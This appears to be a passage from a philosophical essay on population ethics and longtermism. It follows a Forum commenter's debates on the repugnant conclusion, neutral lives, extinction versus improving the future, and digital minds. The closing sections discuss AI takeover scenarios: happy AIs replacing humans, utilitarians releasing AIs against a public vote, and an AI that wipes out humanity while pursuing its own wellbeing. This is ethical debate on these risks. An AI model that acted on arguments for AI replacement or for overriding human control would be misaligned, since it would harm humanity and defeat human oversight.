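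By 2024 St. Jules regarded Meacham's view as implausibly antinatalist, and had found that dropping IIA often fails to bring the benefits claimed in the 2020 comments. With all three of Huemer's futures available, several person-affecting views favor Z, including a form of actualism and one of philosopher Teruji Thomas's asymmetric theories. St. Jules tentatively preferred economist Partha Dasgupta's approach, which has two steps. The first rules out any outcome that is worse than another with the same number of people, which eliminates A+. The second selects the remaining outcome that is best for people who will exist anyway, which is A. St. Jules would still have to modify the approach to make bad lives count, and conceded that if Z contained just one more person, the first step would eliminate nothing and the second would select A+.

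### How good is a barely good life?

Totalists can't avoid the repugnant conclusion, so they usually deny that it is repugnant. Malde set this "can of worms" aside in the 2020 post but discussed it in the comments. Malde suspected that a life barely worth living is much better than the drab one people imagine. If we tend to overrate our own lives, as the philosopher David Benatar argues, then the zero point lies higher than we think, and a life just above it might look quite ordinary.

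Malde's 2022 post, "What is a neutral life like?", considered several ways to locate the zero point. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, put it where a person is indifferent between suicide and continuing to live. Malde sided with Dasgupta's objection that people have reasons to go on living even when their lives are bad, such as religion, fear of dying, loyalty to family and an evolved resistance to suicide. Someone who is indifferent despite these reasons must be well below zero.

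Dasgupta instead asked what the worst life is that we would be willing to create for the sake of the person living it. Malde agreed with the philosopher Christopher Cowie that this is circular, because we would need to know whether the life was good before we could decide. Asking people directly whether their lives are good has other problems, because they may not want to admit that their lives are bad, they remember good experiences more readily than bad ones, and they adapt to misfortune.

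The remaining theory was hedonism, on which the quality of a life depends only on its pleasures and pains. If we plot how someone feels over time, a neutral life is one in which the area above the axis equals the area below it. Malde thought the best way to draw such a graph was experience sampling, in which researchers ask people how they feel at that moment, perhaps eight times a day for a week. People are more willing to say that they feel bad at the moment than that their life is bad. Malde knew of no study that had used the method to find the zero point.

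Commenters pointed out that researchers rarely sample people who are dying or gravely ill, so this plan would miss some of the worst suffering. One commenter also doubted that there is any precise fact about how intense a pleasure is compared with a pain. If there isn't, the two areas have no definite size.

Even if Malde is right about the zero point, raising it pushes many actual lives below zero as well as making the lives in Z more attractive. Malde accepted in the comments that if future people are likely to live near or below neutral, improving their lives may be far more valuable than ensuring they exist. And some people find the conclusion repugnant because of what disappears from the world, not because the lives in Z are drab. A world of two trillion tolerable lives may still lack everything that made the ten billion lives excellent.

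### The very repugnant conclusion

Malde's defence fails against a harsher version of the problem, the very repugnant conclusion. The earlier population of ten billion people at level 100 has a total of 1 trillion. A population of ten billion people in agony at −100 and three trillion people at level 1 has a total of −1 trillion plus 3 trillion, or 2 trillion, so a totalist must prefer it. Saying that barely good lives are better than they sound doesn't help, because the people in agony are far below zero wherever one draws the line. Malde said in 2020 that this conclusion "keeps me somewhat uneasy with total utilitarianism". Another commenter, who was willing to accept the ordinary repugnant conclusion, called the very repugnant conclusion one of the most counterintuitive in population ethics.

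St. Jules suggested giving very bad lives or intense suffering lexical priority. On a strong lexical view, we compare populations first by how much intense suffering they contain, and consider other wellbeing only to break ties. The population with ten billion people in agony is then worse, however many mildly happy people we add to it. The view doesn't avoid the ordinary repugnant conclusion, because nobody in that case suffers intensely.

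A strong lexical view is hard to accept because ordinary happiness would only break ties, and there would almost never be a tie, since nearly everything we do slightly changes the chance that somebody will suffer intensely. St. Jules knew this and had worked on versions that don't ignore everything below the threshold. St. Jules also mentioned rank-discounted utilitarianism, which has no threshold. It ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each successive person less weight, so the misery of the worst off counts for much more than the mild happiness of the best off.

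### Whether happiness counts at all

The commenter who saw no value in extra happiness without suffering offered a more radical solution by denying that C is better than B. The commenter suspected that C seems better because, in real life, extra happiness nearly always relieves some discomfort or satisfies some craving.

Malde asked the commenter to imagine someone who takes a carefree stroll and then goes home to sleep. In a second version, the same person sees the most beautiful sight of their life and feels lasting wonder. The second version seemed better to Malde. The commenter answered that the memory might ease some later suffering, and that this could be influencing Malde's judgement.

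Malde then argued that if welfare means the intrinsic goodness of a person's experience, C must be better than B, because the fifth person has more welfare in C. The commenter replied that, under that definition, positive welfare may not exist. The commenter compared happiness to a vacuum cleaner and suffering to dust, and said that vacuuming a spotless floor for five minutes is no better than vacuuming it for one.

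This position has the theoretical advantages of implying the procreation asymmetry, keeping transitivity and avoiding the very repugnant conclusion. The commenter admitted that it also implies that death is not bad for the person who dies, and pointed to Epicurean and Buddhist precedents. Malde's example can be repaired by supposing that the stroller dies peacefully that night, so that no memory can do any later good. The evening with the beautiful sight will still seem better to most people, and the commenter must say that it isn't.

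### Malde's later comments

Malde has since become more comfortable with some of totalism's unappealing implications. One standard objection to utilitarianism involves a "utility monster", an imaginary being that gets so much more wellbeing out of resources than anyone else that it should receive all of them. Commenting as JKM, Malde asked why this reasoning was obviously wrong, since plenty of utilitarians accept the conclusion. In another comment, Malde complained that an article against impartial utilitarianism had treated an unwelcome conclusion as a refutation, and observed that slave owners wouldn't have liked what impartial utilitarianism implied about slavery either. That is a fair warning about intuitions, but it also applies to Malde's landmine argument, which asks people to reject a theory because they can't accept what it implies.

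Malde suggested adding the very repugnant conclusion to a project that tested responses to choices between populations, and noted that people with suffering-focused views could accept the ordinary repugnant conclusion but reject the very repugnant one. Malde did not say whether a totalist should accept both.

Malde also considered the saturation view, a newer proposal on which variety has value in addition to the amount of wellbeing. On this view, near-identical lives add less and less value, so a vast number of barely good lives need never outweigh a smaller number of excellent ones. Malde was unconvinced that variety matters in itself. Someone who values variety might prefer the worst possible torture alternating with a slightly milder kind to the milder kind going on forever, but Malde just wanted less suffering. One could restrict the value of variety to good experiences, but Malde wasn't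 sure what would justify treating good and bad differently. People may like variety only because they have so often enjoyed it. Malde didn't care whether a polar bear took a route across the Arctic that no bear had walked before, if it made no difference to anyone's welfare.

Still, Malde conceded that the saturation view might be worth adopting if it avoided enough unpalatable conclusions. Malde chose totalism in 2020 for the same kind of reason, so would have reason to abandon it for a theory with fewer objectionable implications.

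## What each view implies about extinction risk from AI

A calculation shows how much the views differ about work on AI. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Malde. Suppose humanity survives the arrival of advanced AI with probability 0.9. A surviving future is worth +100 with probability 0.6 and −100 otherwise, and extinction is worth 0. The calculation leaves out the deaths of people now alive.

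On the total view, a surviving future is worth 20 on average (60 minus 40), so raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × 20, or +0.2. If we count only bad lives and assume that the good futures contain none, a surviving future is worth −40 on average, and the same increase is worth −0.4.

We could instead keep the chance of survival at 0.9 and raise the chance that a surviving future is good from 0.60 to 0.61. On the total view, this replaces −100 with +100, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.01 × 200, or +1.8. If only bad lives count, the gain comes only from avoiding the −100, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.01 × 100, or +0.9. The table also gives the results for a 0.95 chance that a surviving future is good.

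| One more percentage point of | Total view (0.6) | Only bad lives count (0.6) | Total view (0.95) | Only bad lives count (0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.9 | −0.05 |
| Good futures, given survival | +1.8 | +0.9 | +1.8 | +0.9 |

With the first set of numbers, a totalist should work on survival only if a point of survival takes less than a ninth of the resources needed for a point of improvement. With the second set, the threshold is half. Someone who counts only bad lives has no reason to work on survival with either set. The totalist's answer also depends on how bad the bad futures are. If they were merely worthless, then at 0.95 a point of survival would be worth +0.95 and a point of improvement +0.9, which is nearly the same.

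For a presentist, who counts only people alive now, almost nothing in the table matters. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point saves an expected 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive, and the quality of the future matters only as far as those people live to see it. Other views count these deaths too, but including them may not change the result. On the earlier estimate, the future holds 25,000 times as many years of life as living people would lose. If +100 stands for a future of that size, everyone's death today counts for 0.004 on the same scale, far too little to offset the −0.4.

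### Longtermism without the total view

Malde argued in several comment threads that much of the longtermist case for work on AI still holds on person-affecting views. Extinction would still kill billions of people, and AI could also lock in a bad future that people live through. Malde thought that if AI enslaved humanity, with little hope of escape until the universe became uninhabitable, this would be very bad on any plausible person-affecting view. The non-identity problem doesn't usually undermine this judgment, because the lives in question are worse than no life at all for the people living them. Malde listed aligning AI (giving it goals that serve people's interests), improving institutions and values, and saving money to spend later among the projects that would keep their value.

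One commenter accepted the whole list but noted that the "slam-dunk" argument for longtermism usually rests on the loss of trillions of potential people, and a person-affecting view removes that argument. Preventing extinction also seemed more tractable to the commenter, because we have a fair idea of what reduces the near-term risk, such as stopping dangerous biological research, but it is much harder to predict what would prevent enormous suffering in the distant future. Malde agreed that person-affecting views count strongly against work aimed only at preventing extinction, but was more optimistic than the commenter about the alternatives.

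In his review, Plant had called neutrality a "severe challenge" to longtermism. Malde objected that MacAskill disagrees, since MacAskill accepts in his book that neutrality would make a good future seem more important than a long one, and treats both as longtermist aims. Plant answered that he had claimed only that neutrality weakens the case for longtermism. He argued that the challenge is severe in practice because longtermists mostly work on existential risk so that many happy generations can exist. Malde then conceded that accepting neutrality would mean moving some resources away from pure extinction risks, perhaps including engineered pandemics, and towards risks such as misaligned AI and suffering digital minds. By this point they disagreed about little except the word "severe", which seems fair for someone who funds pandemic prevention for the sake of future generations but too strong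 for someone who works on AI.

St. Jules thought the changes would go further. On asymmetric person-affecting views, human extinction could plausibly be good, or unimportant compared with other things, especially if animals count. It could also be very bad, but the case for that is weaker because these views don't count the loss of good lives that would never begin. AI safety work would probably change focus, and some current work might have doubtful value. St. Jules also questioned Malde's broader projects, such as building up the longtermist movement. If few people in the future hold person-affecting views, the movement's extra money and influence might be used for things those views count as bad.

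Malde conceded that it was "very unclear" whether the broad projects were robust to person-affecting views, but still favoured them in the hope that further research would bring people closer to the right population axiology. On AI safety, Malde had assumed that aligning AI with human interests would be good on any ethical view, unless humans didn't care about animals or conscious machines. That exception is a large one, because an AI that obeys people who are indifferent to suffering could be perfectly aligned and still produce the −100 future. St. Jules recommended work by the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering, which study how to prevent suffering on a vast scale.

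### The 2025 vote and digital minds

In March 2025 Malde took part in the EA Forum's debate on extinction. Participants marked on a scale how far they agreed that, "on the margin", making "our extinction" less likely is a better goal to work on than raising the value of the futures in which we survive. "On the margin" meant for the next talented person or donor with no fixed preference, and "extinction" meant the end of all intelligent life that originates on Earth. Tremlett explained in *Announcing* (2025) that increasing the value of futures included preventing permanent dictatorships and futures full of suffering, but excluded anything that improves the future only by making extinction less likely.

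Posting as JackM, Malde voted 36% disagree and called this a question "I could easily change my mind on". Malde argued that digital minds dominate any calculation about the far future, reasoning that also appears in Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025). If all intelligent life dies out, nobody creates digital minds, whether happy or suffering. Malde could not tell which kind people were on course to create. People might make digital minds to use them, which could cause suffering, but they have also gradually extended moral concern to more beings and may continue to do so. Malde therefore put the expected value of preventing extinction close to zero. Raising the moral status of digital minds, learning more about consciousness and improving society's values seemed good to Malde either way.

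St. Jules also preferred improving the future, but for a different reason. In Tremlett's thread, St. Jules denied that it is valuable to bring future beings into existence for their own sake. On this view, preventing extinction would benefit the billions who would otherwise die, while improving the future could benefit an astronomical number of beings who will exist if we survive. Malde's argument does not rely on this premise. He counts every happy digital mind as a gain, as a totalist must, but doubts that the happy ones will outweigh the rest.

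The argument doesn't justify calling the expected value "close to zero". That would be true only if the good and bad futures almost exactly balanced, and with stakes this large, even a slight imbalance in favour of the good ones would make extinction a huge loss. The comparison with improving the future is better supported. In the illustration, if a surviving future had a 0.51 chance of being good, a point of survival would be worth +0.02, compared with +1.8 for a point of improvement.

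Dylan Richardson agreed in the thread that digital minds dominate, but saw no reason to expect suffering to be as likely as happiness. The most useful machine, if it felt anything, might feel bliss at being useful. Pleasure also seems to outweigh pain in most moments of animal life, and the worst suffering of wild animals comes from parasites and painful deaths, which have no obvious digital equivalent. Malde pointed to factory farming in reply, where people cause tremendous suffering as an unwanted by-product of using animals. Slavery might be an even better analogy, because people could find digital minds more useful if they denied them freedom. Malde suspected that a passer-by would think it crazy to create digital minds just so they could live good lives.

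Richardson replied that animals and slaves are not suited to the ways people use them. Chickens don't thrive in crowded sheds, and slaves have to be forced to work. A company designing a machine from scratch would have good reason to make it willing. But Malde did not see why a happier machine would be more productive, since productivity depends on computing power, algorithms and data. If success makes a machine happy, one with an impossible task might suffer indefinitely. We also may not know whether a machine is conscious.

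Richardson accepted much of this, thought people might well create conscious machines by accident, and ended up estimating that suffering minds were at least half as likely as generally happy ones. If the only possibilities are a good future and an equally bad one, the chance of a good one is then at most two in three. That makes a point of survival worth at most +0.33 to a totalist, still far below +1.8. So even the critic's estimate supports Malde's vote, unless improving the future is much harder than preventing extinction.

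Many participants thought it was. One of them, posting as Buck, thought improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Tremlett also doubted that anyone could choose the values of a superintelligent AI, and was uneasy about shaping the future in detail because the utopias of a century ago would probably seem bad today.

Malde took up a version of this worry later, as JKM, in a discussion of whether we are clueless about the long-run effects of our actions. Malde gave spreading concern for digital minds as an example of something we are not clueless about. People might feel preached at and react against the advocacy, but Malde thought careful advocates could limit that risk, and that the chance of averting a moral catastrophe outweighed it. This is a reasonable guess about the direction of the effect, but we would also need to know its size to compare it with preventing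 extinction.

### Better Futures and existential security

MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* (August 2025) argues for making good futures better instead of only avoiding near-worthless ones. His Forum post *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025) summarises the argument, treating the value of the future as the chance of Surviving multiplied by Flourishing, the fraction of the best feasible value that we achieve if we survive. If the chance of Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, guaranteeing survival would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, while achieving the best feasible future would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 36 times as much. MacAskill also thinks flourishing is more neglected, since most people badly want to stay alive but few worry about moral mistakes thousands of years from now. He admits that if the argument fails, it will be because flourishing is too hard to improve.

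In his comment on the post, Malde added that survival could be bad, so promoting flourishing is much more robustly good. For example, if most wild animals have bad lives, the world may already be bad on balance, and survival would be good only if we solved that problem or outweighed it. MacAskill agreed with the general point but not with the example. The sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so he expected digital beings to outnumber wild animals more than a billion to one in our solar system alone. Malde had also noticed a problem with the example, since a catastrophe might kill every human but leave the wild animals alive.

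MacAskill's version of the argument appeals less to people with person-affecting views than Malde's does. Turning a pleasant future into a magnificent one usually means creating different, happier people. Under the strict asymmetry, this has no value because neither future contains bad lives. Someone who holds the asymmetry would support only the part of the programme that prevents misery.

Malde had an objection to the model as well. Getting through this century isn't enough, because humanity could still die out in the next one. What matters is "existential security", a lasting reduction of the risk to a very low level, and we may be nowhere near the ceiling on that. MacAskill's reply to JackM had three parts:

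- Later extinction would reduce the value of surviving now and of flourishing now in the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the comparison. (If it halved every value in the illustration, +0.2 and +1.8 would become +0.1 and +0.9, and the ratio would still be nine.)
- Reducing long-term risk might be better than either, but the ways to do it, such as making human decisions wiser, look more like work on flourishing.
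- If we survive the next century, the future is probably very long, because advanced technology and settlements in space would protect civilisation from most disasters.

The first reply's arithmetic is correct, but Malde's point still matters for a different argument, that a world that barely avoids catastrophe is likely to be badly run and so have a poor future. Malde answered that the relevant worlds are those that achieve existential security, which might be better run. If so, work that achieves lasting safety would preserve better futures than work that only prevents the next disaster.

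Malde soon asked Forethought, the research organisation behind the essays, whether its conclusions meant that longtermists should radically cut spending on biological and nuclear risks, and whether some approaches to aligning AI could harm future digital minds. By 2026, Malde had expressed sympathy in a Forum profile for the view that improving futures in which humanity survives "may be at least as important as reducing extinction risk" on the current margin. The profile listed AI-driven concentration of power, AI rights and research on priorities as Malde's main interests. The statement about extinction risk is cautious, and is compatible with thinking that extinction would be terrible.

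In May 2026 Hutchinson described a similar shift among longtermists generally and was not sure it was justified, since few effects are as certain to last as extinction. MacAskill replied that he saw a less than 1% chance that some event by 2100 prevents Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance that some event meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation. The first figure is low partly because he doesn't count an AI takeover as preventing that spread, even if it kills every human.

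### If happy AIs replaced humans

Ben West commented on MacAskill's post that giving digital beings rights might protect them but disempower humans, who would soon be vastly outnumbered. Malde replied that many people would call a world full of happy digital beings a flourishing one, whoever was in charge. To support this, he quoted an exchange between the philosopher Peter Singer and the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen imagined aliens who might wipe out humanity and be happier on Earth than we could be, and doubted that any utilitarian would fight on their side. Singer answered that he would.

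David Mathers found this chilling and called it support for genocide, at least in theory. He was reminded of the excuse that settlers could use Native Americans' land to support a larger population. Malde responded that genocide means targeting a group as such, whereas Singer would side with whoever produced more wellbeing, and only in a war that was already inevitable. Mathers still disagreed, arguing that killing a people as a means to something else is genocide too, and that nobody would excuse a volunteer in a war of extermination because the war had already started.

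Mathers has the stronger argument in this exchange, and Malde's next answer relied less on definitions. Malde considers utilitarianism the best moral theory available but is not certain of it, and so gives some weight to moral rules against atrocities. Malde would support something that looked like an atrocity only if very confident of a large benefit, and thinks such confidence is "almost impossible to come by" in practice. This makes Malde unlikely to side with the aliens, but it goes beyond the total view, which on its own would favour replacement whenever the newcomers' extra happiness exceeded everything humanity lost.

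The answer is firmer on most person-affecting views. Killing everyone alive would be terrible for those people, and AIs that don't yet exist would gain nothing by coming into existence. Once conscious AIs exist, their interests also count, so the answer becomes less firm.

In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks attacked the utilitarian position in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion*. Hendrycks warns that AIs could become real utility monsters, to which total utilitarianism would give everything. The article mentions a compromise in a paper by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that gives such AIs 99.99% of resources and humans the rest. Hendrycks argues that utilitarians at AI companies could be dangerous even if none of them wants humans to die out. For example, if the public voted to keep humans in control, these utilitarians might release AIs they trusted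 more and accept some risk of extinction.

Malde responded in the Forum thread *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* that effective altruists worry about human extinction "almost obsessively". A utilitarian can also want humans to survive and stay in control, because AIs might be incapable of wellbeing, might suffer, or might fail to create a flourishing future. Besides objecting to the rejection of a theory for its unwelcome conclusions, Malde mainly complained that the article hardly discussed whether impartiality is a good principle. In other comments, posted as JKM, Malde asked what could justify a special bias towards humans, and noted that impartiality doesn't require utilitarianism, since a theory of rights could cover all sentient beings.

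That last point lets us reject both Hendrycks's conclusion and favouritism towards humans. If every sentient being has a right not to be killed, it would be wrong for happy AIs to replace us and wrong for us to treat them as slaves. Malde's three reasons for keeping humans in control protect us less securely, because each depends on assumptions about AI that could prove false. They justify caution while we know so little about machine consciousness, but they would give a totalist no reason to resist AIs that were shown to be happier than us and likely to make a better future.

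Another commenter in the thread argued that even someone who wanted happy AIs to take over would first have to solve the alignment problem, because a misaligned AI would pursue arbitrary goals instead of anyone's wellbeing. Malde wasn't sure, because an AI told to maximise its own wellbeing might succeed but also do things its makers never intended, such as wiping out humanity. That AI would be misaligned by any ordinary standard, but a totalist would still have to count its wellbeing when judging the outcome.
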